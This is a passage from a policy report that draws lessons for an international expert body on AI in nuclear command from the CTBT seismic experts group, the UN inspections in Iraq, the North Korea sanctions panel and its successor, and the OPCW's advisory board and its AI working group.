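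Politics still came into the technical work. At the 1977 meeting the Soviet delegate insisted on more than one international data centre, with one in the Soviet Union. Several delegates said that one was enough on scientific and technical grounds, and the Dutch delegate added that a second would be a political requirement and outside the group's remit. The group eventually recommended several centres "in order to achieve a reliability acceptable to all". Basham admitted that he did not really understand why the Soviet Union wanted more than one.

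He also noticed that the Soviet experts wanted the report to be as optimistic as possible about what the network could detect. He assumed they hoped to show that seismic data alone could verify a ban. The United States believed that verification would also need some form of on-site inspection. An apparently neutral calculation of detection thresholds could therefore help one side in the negotiations. Any group that estimates the error rates of AI warning systems should expect similar pressure, since a low figure would help a government that wants to deploy them.

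Basham did not expect the group's first report to surprise any seismologist. He was tempted to say that its most important achievement was "visibility": two dozen scientists from East, West and the non-aligned countries had talked for two years and agreed. He was probably right at that stage, because the group had not yet tested anything.

### The first global test, 1984

By 1978 the group had settled on a network of more than 50 stations that would report on two levels. For every seismic signal, a station would quickly send a few measurements, such as the wave's arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording, which contained far more data, only on request. Many stations still sent their results by telex.

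The members disagreed about when to try this out. In 1977 Norway wanted results from an experiment before the end of 1978, while the Soviet Union wanted to wait until a treaty was in force. The first global test took place in 1984, still without a treaty, and its three experimental data centres were in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Whatever made the Soviet Union change its mind, a government's first refusal to take part in an exercise was evidently not final.

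In a trial from 15 October to 14 December 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent measurements to the three centres. Most used the telecommunications network that national weather services run through the World Meteorological Organization. The official account, the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), reports that on average 74 per cent of the messages reached the centres at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after the centres had asked again for missing ones. The figure was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru.

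Many of the causes were mundane. Some countries used the wrong message headers or joined too late for the weather network to prepare. Staff made mistakes when typing messages by hand. Some operators still split long messages into pages, an old habit that caused modern automatic receivers to fail.

The exercise also revealed problems, very few of which would have shown up in a design on paper. Some seismologists did not know where a "local" event ended and a "regional" one began, and some could not always tell a small earthquake from an industrial explosion. One station had to deal with 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The group concluded that two weeks of preparation had been far too short and that the next exercise would need at least six. It also called for clearer definitions, wider use of digital recorders and a better procedure for resending lost messages.

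### The tests of 1991 and 1995

For the second test, participants sent full recordings as well as measurements. The test collected 42 days of data between 22 April and 9 June 1991, using 60 stations in 34 countries and a fourth data centre in Canberra. The communication links worked much better, but according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), about a fifth of the signal reports arrived late. More than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event, partly because countries had reported many small local tremors. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and very few were in Africa or South America.

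The four centres also disagreed, although they were supposed to be analysing the same data. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' results, and about 60 per cent appeared in at least three. The centres had exchanged draft results every day to reconcile them, so the disagreement was a weakness in the design.

After fifteen years the group had still not studied how the data could help identify the source of a seismic event. Without that identification, a government would know that the ground had shaken but not whether a bomb was responsible. The group called the subject crucial for states monitoring a test ban. Identifying the source is also the step closest to accusing someone, which may be why the group came to it so late.

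The group then cut the number of data centres in its design from four to one, near Washington. About 50 primary stations would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would send it on request. Dahlman attributes these changes to the results of the second test and rapid progress in computers and communications. The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 probably helped too, since the Soviet delegation had insisted on more than one centre.

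The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence. The plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Dahlman gives the actual numbers as 43 and 90, with 60 countries taking part, while Console puts participation at "over 50 nations". By either count, more countries took part than in the earlier tests, but the test was still short of primary stations.

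This was in effect a prototype of the future system. Scientists from many countries worked at the centre near Washington, and engineers added new functions every few months. The centre ran until early 2000, well after governments had agreed the treaty, so the new organisation in Vienna could take over working software. By the end, the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events.

### What passed into the treaty

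The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The negotiators had relied heavily on the group's work, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there. Dahlman traces the treaty's monitoring system back to the group's 1978 design. The seismic network also became the model for three others, which detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. The plan provides for 337 facilities altogether, of which the treaty organisation had certified 303 by November 2021.

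The limits on the group's mandate also carried over. The secretariat in Vienna collects and analyses data, but the member states decide whether someone has broken the treaty. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose secretariat has a larger part in such assessments. This protects the technical staff in Vienna from having to accuse a government, but it means each state needs its own scientists to interpret suspicious events. Norway gives this job to NORSAR, but many smaller countries have nothing comparable.

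It is hard to say how much credit the group deserves for the treaty. Most of the detailed accounts come from its former members, including its second chairman and its scientific secretary, who would naturally think their work important. Ringdal and colleagues themselves describe the negotiations of 1994 to 1996 as a "window of political opportunity". Seismologists did not create that opportunity, but it was brief, and negotiators might well have missed it if they'd had to invent and test a monitoring system from nothing.

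### North Korea's tests

The treaty is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring system operates anyway. North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Ringdal and colleagues write that the network detected all six, the data centre in Vienna analysed them, and the organisation reported quickly to the states that had signed. It had done the same after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998.

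This is a good record, but North Korea announced its tests and made little effort to hide them. A state that tried to muffle a very small explosion would be harder to catch. Until the treaty enters into force, members cannot use it to demand an inspection of the site. Detection also did not stop North Korea from testing again.

A permanent network can fall behind the science too. Dahlman points out that research institutes have since built many seismic stations as good as the official ones. For any particular area, the two sets together can monitor far more than the treaty's network alone. He warns that systems defined by a treaty risk becoming obsolete. That risk is greater for AI, which changes much faster than seismology.

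### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The seismologists' group is an attractive model for an expert body on AI and nuclear risk. Others have wanted to copy it, including VERTIC (2019), a treaty verification organisation that proposed a similar group for nuclear disarmament. But the seismologists had an advantage that AI specialists would lack.

Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can record another's nuclear tests without its consent. During the Cold War the United States paid for NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in Norway, partly to record Soviet tests. When researchers later checked the array's records against lists of American and Soviet tests, "NORSAR had them all", according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. AI software inside a command system produces no such signal, so foreign instruments would not detect a new model in an early-warning network.

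The group could also practise on earthquakes, which happen every day and which every country can record. Scientists from hostile states could therefore spend months comparing results without revealing anything about a nuclear weapon, and they could check their answers against the catalogues of independent earthquake centres.

The nearest equivalent for AI might be a space launch or an announced missile test, which the warning satellites of several countries can observe at once. Governments could compare how their systems classified it, but they would be reluctant to share the data because it would show how good their sensors are. The comparison would also cover only detection, not the AI that interprets an adversary's intentions or advises a leader.

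An AI group would also need to work faster than the seismologists, who took eight years to reach their first global test. They could take that long because the physics of seismic waves stayed the same. An AI group that took eight years would be testing methods for models that nobody used any more. To avoid this, the group would need to start small exercises in its first year or two and repeat them often.

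The political conditions are also worse than in 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva conference and both sent scientists to the new group. In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against resolution 80/23. A mandate as narrow as the seismologists' would not guarantee that either country took part, but it might make participation easier, since the experts would not decide whether AI belongs in nuclear command.

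### What governments could still work on together

An AI group could begin by defining terms. The first seismic test went wrong partly because participants interpreted the same instructions differently, and "human control" is much easier to interpret differently than "local earthquake". Without describing their own systems, governments could agree, for example, on what counts as a false alarm, or on when a person has reviewed a machine's recommendation rather than merely approved it.

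They could also develop common test methods. A group might specify how to measure a warning model's error rate, check its performance when a sensor fails, and find out whether operators trust it too much. Each government would run the tests on its own equipment and could keep the results secret. Its engineers would have a better test, although other countries would have no proof that it had run the tests.

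Exercises on invented data could go further. The organisers would write a fictional record of signals from satellites and radars, perhaps including a space launch, a broken sensor and an attempt to deceive the system. National teams would analyse it with models built for the exercise, so that nobody had to bring real warning software. They would report what they thought had happened, how confident they were, and when a person had stepped in. Because the organisers would know the right answer, they could study where teams went wrong or disagreed, much as the seismologists compared their four data centres in 1991.

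The nuclear officers and machine-learning specialists in such a group would take time to understand each other. Dahlman describes a later project in which experts in data analysis and seismology needed several meetings to work out how one field could help the other.

Tests on invented data cannot reliably show how a system will perform in real use, as the seismologists recognised in their own work. By 1984 they had a method that used simulated earthquakes to estimate what their network could detect. They found it useful but agreed that only a full exercise with working stations would give an accurate answer. An AI group could rehearse the communications and human decisions realistically, but no exercise could make up for the lack of data from a real attack. If a model failed on invented data, its owners would have a good reason to keep it out of a warning system, but a pass would be much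 weaker evidence that the model was fit for one.

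## Security Council bodies: the Iraq inspectors and the North Korea panel

The seismologists who prepared the test ban could not enter a country without permission or accuse a government of cheating. The Security Council has created expert bodies with much greater authority, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. Two successive bodies searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, and a third reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. All three depended on the Council's permanent members, and none could continue once those members disagreed seriously enough about its work.

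### What UNSCOM could do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme.

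UNSCOM's inspectors had unusually broad rights, which the UN quotes in its history of the commission. They could travel anywhere in Iraq without notice and enter any site, above or below ground. They could copy any record, interview people, install monitoring equipment and take samples abroad for analysis. By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions.

In practice Iraq contested many of these visits. The mandate also included respect for Iraq's sovereignty, which Iraqi officials cited when they objected to inspections of presidential sites and military and intelligence buildings. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, attributes much of the trouble to the resolution's loose wording. Many inspectors had expected to finish within about a year.

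UNSCOM still achieved much. In early 1999 a panel chaired by Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, reviewed its results for the Council. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*, reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. UNSCOM had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents, and had uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq concealed until 1995. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. It was hardly neutral, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*), but later searches of Iraq found little to contradict its conclusion.

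The remaining questions were mostly about weapons that Iraq said it had already destroyed. In 1991 it had secretly got rid of missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and many of the documents about them, so UNSCOM could not confirm the quantities. Because Iraq had lied before, the inspectors did not believe its later explanations. Iraq then had to prove that it had nothing left, which UNMOVIC's retrospective describes as often "mission impossible".

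The same difficulty would arise with AI in nuclear command. If a government said that no trained model influenced its missile warnings, it could show inspectors the computers it used, but the inspectors could not tell whether they had seen them all.

### Borrowed staff and borrowed intelligence

UNSCOM had no regular UN budget. It spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice as much. Almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors were on loan from governments, which kept paying them.

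This arrangement had advantages at first. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months, and many countries sent their best people, although the quality later declined. Some of these specialists would also have been hard to recruit on the open market, because very few people have worked on producing biological weapons in bulk and they come from a handful of states. An AI body would have similar trouble recruiting people who have run a nuclear warning centre.

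The inspectors also needed intelligence because Iraq was moving and hiding what they were looking for. In 1996 and 1997, they carried commercial radio scanners to intercept the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. It was plausibly connected to their task because the same forces guarded both the weapons and the president.

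The United States gave UNSCOM the material that concerned weapons and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes press reports that the material it kept helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. American officials responded that UN resolutions had called on governments to assist the inspectors with intelligence.

A more damaging story appeared in March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. American technicians on loan to UNSCOM had built the relays. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons. UNSCOM did not know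 about the operation. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided that the stakes in Iraq justified it.

Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers". The White House and the State Department declined to discuss the details.

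The disclosures did not end the inspections. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the UN withdrew its staff in December, just before the American and British air strikes. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and this now seemed partly justified. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

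Nuclear-armed states would probably think of this episode first if someone proposed sending experts into their command centres. An outsider who examined an AI model used for missile warning could learn where the sensors are weak and how long operators take to react. Even if the outsider was honest, the host government would have to consider who had seconded them and who had supplied their laptop.

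### UNMOVIC's safeguards

The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Inside Defense. UNMOVIC inherited all of UNSCOM's rights of access. The Council and the new chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, mainly changed how the inspectorate was run.

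Blix's organisational plan, which the UN (2000) published that April, put most of the staff on UN contracts. These staff could not seek or receive instructions from any government. The commission would accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. It bought most of its own equipment with a small share of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales, so that it no longer had to rely on technicians and devices from the same few countries.

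The rules on intelligence were just as strict. Governments could give information only to the chairman or to a single office, whose head would judge how useful it was. The plan said the flow "must be one-way only", although staff could ask a government to clarify what it had sent. UNMOVIC could therefore use a tip from the CIA, but it could not share what it found on site with the agency in return.

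The third change was a College of Commissioners. The Secretary-General appointed its 16 members in March 2000, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Sign of UNMOVIC Beginning Work* (2000) reported. They met at least every three months to advise Blix on policy and on his reports to the Council. Members served as individuals, but some expressed their governments' views, according to UNMOVIC's retrospective, which describes this as partly useful. Permanent members could raise objections in the College before those objections led to a dispute in the Council. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the new structure moved the emphasis from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman.

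UNMOVIC lost some expertise because of the safeguards. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the new commission eventually kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. To make up for this, it gave every inspector several weeks of training, whereas most UNSCOM inspectors had learned on the job. It also had a list of trained specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could hire at short notice.

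Despite UNMOVIC's better rules, Baghdad refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years. Russia had also limited its support for the commission. Its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, wrote that Russia's acceptance of the work would depend on the specific form the plans took (Rice 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*).

### What the inspectors found in 2003

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, as American forces were gathering in the Gulf. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council the following March that his teams had met far fewer obstacles than UNSCOM had, which he thought might well be due to "strong outside pressure". UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 750 inspections at 550 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*.

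The main discovery concerned the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared and argued was legal. An international panel of experts calculated that its range exceeded the limit. Iraq accepted the result, and UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 50 missiles by the time it left Iraq, according to the UN's account of Blix's last briefing.

The inspectors could not confirm what intelligence agencies had told them about other weapons. The agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units. UNMOVIC's teams found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers with seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar to search for underground factories and found none. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. He told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months. The UN withdrew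 his staff on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

In June, Blix (2003) summed up the inspectors' work for the last time in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*. UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its forbidden programmes. But he did not declare Iraq disarmed, because large quantities of old weapons remained unaccounted for. In February, he had said of such weapons that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that he could not exclude the possibility either. The British inquiry into the war quotes that statement in *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*.

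The United States and Britain did not let the UN inspectors return after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led force of more than a thousand people, searched the occupied country instead. The group published its final report in autumn 2004 under Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found some old chemical shells but no sign of new production. It also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which inspectors could hardly have learned by visiting sites.

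UNMOVIC's findings, reached after less than four months of inspections, therefore held up well. Many of the missing weapons had been gone for more than a decade. The survey group had advantages that no UN body would get, including captured documents and imprisoned officials, but it reached much the same answer on the main question.

This is strong evidence that a well-run international team can judge a technical question better than national intelligence agencies, but it doesn't show that governments will wait for the team's answer. UNMOVIC's careful wording on unaccounted weapons was also easy to misuse, because people who already believed the weapons existed could read it as support. An expert body on AI would constantly have to write about uncertainty, and could expect governments to quote only the parts they liked.

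### The North Korea panel and its renewal date

The panel of experts on North Korea had much weaker powers and could not inspect anything inside the country. The Council created it in 2009 to help the committee that oversees sanctions on North Korea. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They collected information from governments and other sources and wrote two reports a year on how North Korea was evading sanctions and who was helping.

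Journalists often obtained these reports before the Council released them. The leaks limited what a permanent member could achieve by delaying publication, as China did in 2011, but they also gave governments a reason to be careful about what they told the panel. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change a report that described Russian violations. A body that writes about nuclear-armed states should expect both leaks and pressure to change its reports, and it can reduce them by publishing on a fixed date without anyone's approval.

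The panel's biggest weakness was that the Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 the United States proposed a routine extension to April 2025. The Council postponed the vote by several days to allow more negotiation, but the sponsors put forward the same draft, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March, 13 of the 15 members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

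Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that Western countries were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had become "irrelevant" (AP, 2024). Russia also accused the panel of concentrating on trivial matters. The veto came weeks after the panel had said it was looking into reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia (Bottollier-Depois, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*, 2024). Five governments called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations, including into Russia's own violations (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). The timing makes the accusation hard to dismiss, whatever one thinks of the sanctions.

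The panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions stayed in force. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every spring, so any of the five permanent members could end it with a veto, as Russia did. The sanctions had no expiry date, so lifting them would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

The clearest practical lesson from the panel's history is that if one government can block a body's renewal, the body is at greatest risk just after reporting something important about that government. A General Assembly mandate would avoid the veto, and even a Security Council mandate would be much harder to end if it had no expiry date.

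### A replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the North Korea panel's work. They were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The team was not part of the UN, so nobody could veto it.

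The team has been productive, though slower than the panel, with three reports in its first two years. The first, published in May 2025, about a year after Russia closed the panel, covered the trade that the panel had been investigating. The team found that North Korea had sent arms and troops to Russia and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.

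The second report covered hacking and the North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. The team estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, most of it from a single cryptocurrency exchange (Dawn, *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the study one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. By July 2026, Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina had responded to the report's allegations. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into suspected money laundering (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*).

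The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out that September. Its longest chapter covers North Korean workers in Russia. The team notified 35 countries in advance and included their replies where these contained something new. An AI body could sensibly copy this procedure, because it lets governments correct mistakes before publication and gives them less excuse to complain that they were caught by surprise.

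The team gets its evidence from its member governments and public sources, and it acknowledges that it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used. Its members are the United States and ten American allies or close partners. *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that North Korea called the team a "ghost group". North Korea has also called it illegal and unconnected to the UN. North Korea disliked the old panel too, so we learn little from its opinion of the team. But the Secretary-General appointed the old panel's members, so a sceptical government in Africa or Asia could not easily dismiss their reports as the work of one side.

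The team has also not fixed the UN's own sanctions system. The Council's sanctions committee still exists, but as of August 2026 it had no chair for the year.

A coalition like the team might help supporters of an AI body get around American or Russian opposition, but it would work less well than it does for sanctions. Much of the evidence on sanctions is outside North Korea, in the ports, banks and companies of other countries, so a coalition can investigate without North Korea's help. Evidence on AI in nuclear command, however, is almost entirely inside the states concerned. A coalition could publish useful research on how AI models fail, but it would know little about Russian or Chinese systems beyond what its members' intelligence services had learned.

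### Coercion and consent

There is an obvious objection to using any of these bodies as a model. Iraq accepted inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire after losing a war. North Korea was under sanctions it could not lift. A body on AI and nuclear risk would deal with nine nuclear-armed states, five of which have a Security Council veto, and nobody can send inspectors into their command centres against their will.

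UNMOVIC made much the same point in its retrospective on the Iraq inspections, which says that the power to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections". When reporters asked State Department spokesman James Rubin in 1999 whether spying through UNSCOM would harm arms control elsewhere, he replied that Iraq was "a unique case in history" because other arrangements are voluntary. Rubin had an interest in playing down the damage, but he was right that Iraq differed in this way.

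Coercion also made the inspectors' job harder in some ways. Iraq believed that whatever it disclosed, the inspectors would ask for more and the sanctions would stay, so it had little reason to be frank. UNMOVIC's retrospective contrasts this with South Africa and Libya, which admitted past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. Those inspections proceeded without incident, and the inspectors accepted the two governments' declarations.

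The objection rules out UNSCOM's rights of access as a model, at least for the foreseeable future. It is much weaker against the lessons about staff and intelligence. Those lessons probably matter more in a voluntary AI body, because a nuclear-armed state that suspected spying could leave at once, whereas Iraq could not formally withdraw when it suspected the inspectors of spying.

Putting everyone on a permanent UN contract would be the safest answer to that suspicion, but it would exclude most of the people who understand nuclear command, because they are serving officers or officials. UNMOVIC's list of specialists suggests a compromise. A small permanent staff could work for the UN full time and call in officers from many countries for particular studies, on short UN contracts that forbid them to take instructions from their governments. Some would still feel loyal to those governments,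 but no single country would supply most of the experts or all of the equipment, as the United States came close to doing for parts of UNSCOM's work.

Renewal dates are harder to settle because the governments most reluctant to join are also the most likely to insist on them. They will not want to be tied to a body whose reports they cannot predict. One way to accommodate them would be to let any state withdraw its cooperation at set intervals while the body continued for the others. Under that rule, Russia could have stopped cooperating with the North Korea panel in 2024 without closing it.

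## Standing advisory boards at the OPCW, the IAEA and the UN

The panel of experts on North Korea lost its mandate because one government could block the renewal. Three older expert groups, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA and the UN itself, have lasted for decades. Each advises the head of its organisation and leaves inspections and accusations to others. Governments therefore have less reason to fear these groups than they had to fear the panel, but can also ignore them more easily.

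### The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the OPCW in The Hague checks that member states comply. All member states meet in a conference, 41 of them sit on an Executive Council, and a Director-General runs the staff. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections at chemical plants in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

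Article VIII of the convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board alongside these bodies. The board helps the Director-General give specialised advice to the conference, the council and individual governments. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General appoints 25 of them for their scientific expertise. They serve in a personal capacity for up to two consecutive three-year terms. They keep their ordinary jobs, as *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), an essay on the board's work, points out.

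The board exists under the convention, so it has no renewal date that a hostile government could exploit. It also stays out of the OPCW's most dangerous disputes. In January 2026, for example, a separate team of investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. A government that resents such a finding can target the investigators and leave alone the chemists who advise on laboratory methods.

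### A temporary working group, step by step

The board's 25 members cannot cover every field, so the Director-General may create temporary working groups under it. One such group covered AI, and its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the group's terms of reference, membership and timetable.

In April 2024 the Director-General met ten outside experts on AI, and in July he told the Executive Council that he would set up a group. He appointed a board member, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture, to chair it. The terms of reference gave the group one year, starting on 1 January 2025, to study six technical areas, ranging from software that plans chemical syntheses to simulations for training inspectors.

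For each area, the group had to explain what AI had newly made possible, what still limited it, and which non-technical factors might speed up or slow its adoption. The Director-General asked six more questions about the convention itself, including what signs might reveal misuse of AI, which tools the OPCW could already use, and how AI might make verification easier or harder. The group could also consider relevant uses of AI that his questions didn't cover.

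Only three of the group's 15 members sat on the board. The others included university chemists, an Austrian army colonel and researchers from Google DeepMind and a Chinese state institute. One came from Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical syntheses. The group later recommended that the OPCW keep a list of such companies and alert them to the risks of misuse. People who build these tools know things outsiders do not, but they also have a commercial interest in how the tools are regulated. A body on AI and nuclear risk that recruited from companies would need its members to declare such interests publicly.

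The members divided into four subgroups. The full group met in The Hague in April, in Shanghai in June and in the Netherlands again in September, and held video meetings every two weeks from March to November. They heard 26 presentations, including three from OPCW staff on what inspectors need and what limits their work. They agreed on the findings by consensus, and some of them met in December to draft the report. They used a commercial language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine contributions into draft text, which human experts reviewed. A group with access to secret information about nuclear command could not safely do this with an ordinary online service.

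A working group's report then goes to the full board for adoption and to the Director-General for endorsement. The Director-General replies in writing to the board's reports and sends the reply to the Executive Council, as happened after the board's April 2025 session (OPCW, 2025). The staff can carry out some recommendations themselves, while others need money or a decision from governments. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Peter Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, the AI group's former vice-chair, describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral", with the politics left to the Director-General and member states.

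### What the AI group found

The group published its report in March 2026, with 16 recommendations. Its main worry was that AI makes some of the skills needed for chemical weapons easier to replace. Retrosynthesis, for example, means working backwards from the desired molecule to simpler ingredients, and it used to require long experience. AI tools can now suggest the route, the ingredients and the reaction conditions, although someone still has to obtain the materials and equipment.

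Remote laboratories could weaken another barrier. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment, so the customer never handles the chemicals. The group cited a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Most of these laboratories are still in advanced research centres. If they spread, inspectors may no longer be able to rely on familiar signs, such as a group of trained chemists working in one place.

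The group also saw uses for AI inside the OPCW. The group recommended a system to digitise and translate the declarations that governments submit about their chemicals and facilities, and to make the data searchable. An expert would review every record, and AI could then look for inconsistencies that a person might miss. The group wanted the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, because without them the OPCW would have trouble judging the tools companies offered.

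The group suggested that the OPCW explore AI tools to look for new ways of making known chemical warfare agents, especially from ingredients that governments do not control. The results could help inspectors prepare, but they would also be valuable to anyone planning to make such weapons, so the OPCW would have to guard them well. Its staff detected and blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between the council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026. An AI and nuclear body that collected information about weaknesses in warning systems would be an even more attractive target.

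The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" because AI changes so quickly. It recommended continued monitoring through staff assessments, meetings of experts or new groups under the board. This conclusion is good evidence for a standing body, especially from people whose own mandate had just ended. It also supports the OPCW's combination of a permanent board and short-lived groups, which lets the Director-General bring in AI specialists without giving them seats for six years.

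Governments began to respond to the report before the board had adopted it or the Director-General had endorsed it. On 10 March 2026 he told the Executive Council that it was already online. In a statement to the same session, the European Union (2026) welcomed the findings and wanted outside experts and civil society to stay involved. The EU and the United States had both helped to pay for the group.

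India (2026) was more guarded. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among member states on what they would cost and how they might change the staff's structure and priorities. It also insisted on data security and human oversight. These are fair questions, especially since late payments forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025. But they also show that a technical recommendation becomes a matter for negotiation once it requires new staff.

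### Advice that worked and advice that stalled

Some of the board's advice has changed what governments and laboratories do. It has informed the methods that the OPCW's designated laboratories use to analyse samples. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* reports that Britain also changed its guidance to companies on what they must declare, following the board's 2016 advice.

That advice dealt with a gap that only a chemist would be likely to notice. The convention lists chemicals that governments must declare, often with their registry numbers. But a chemical can exist in versions whose atoms have different masses or are arranged differently in space, and these may have different registry numbers or none. A company might therefore have argued that its version was not on the list. The board advised that listing a chemical covers all such versions of it.

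Governments did much less with the board's advice on biological production. Under the convention, they must declare large plants that produce certain organic chemicals "by synthesis". When diplomats negotiated the text, the phrase mostly meant conventional chemistry, but companies now make many chemicals with microbes or enzymes. The board advised more than once that the phrase should cover any process designed to form a chemical. Member states discussed this for years without agreeing on an interpretation.

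Both questions were about what the convention's wording covers, and the board answered both clearly. Britain could change its own guidance on its own, but a common rule on biological production needed agreement among all the members, some of whose companies would have faced new paperwork and possibly inspections. An AI and nuclear body should expect the same pattern. A government could quietly adopt the body's advice on testing a warning system, while a shared definition of human control would need governments that disagree to accept the same wording.

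### The IAEA's private advisers

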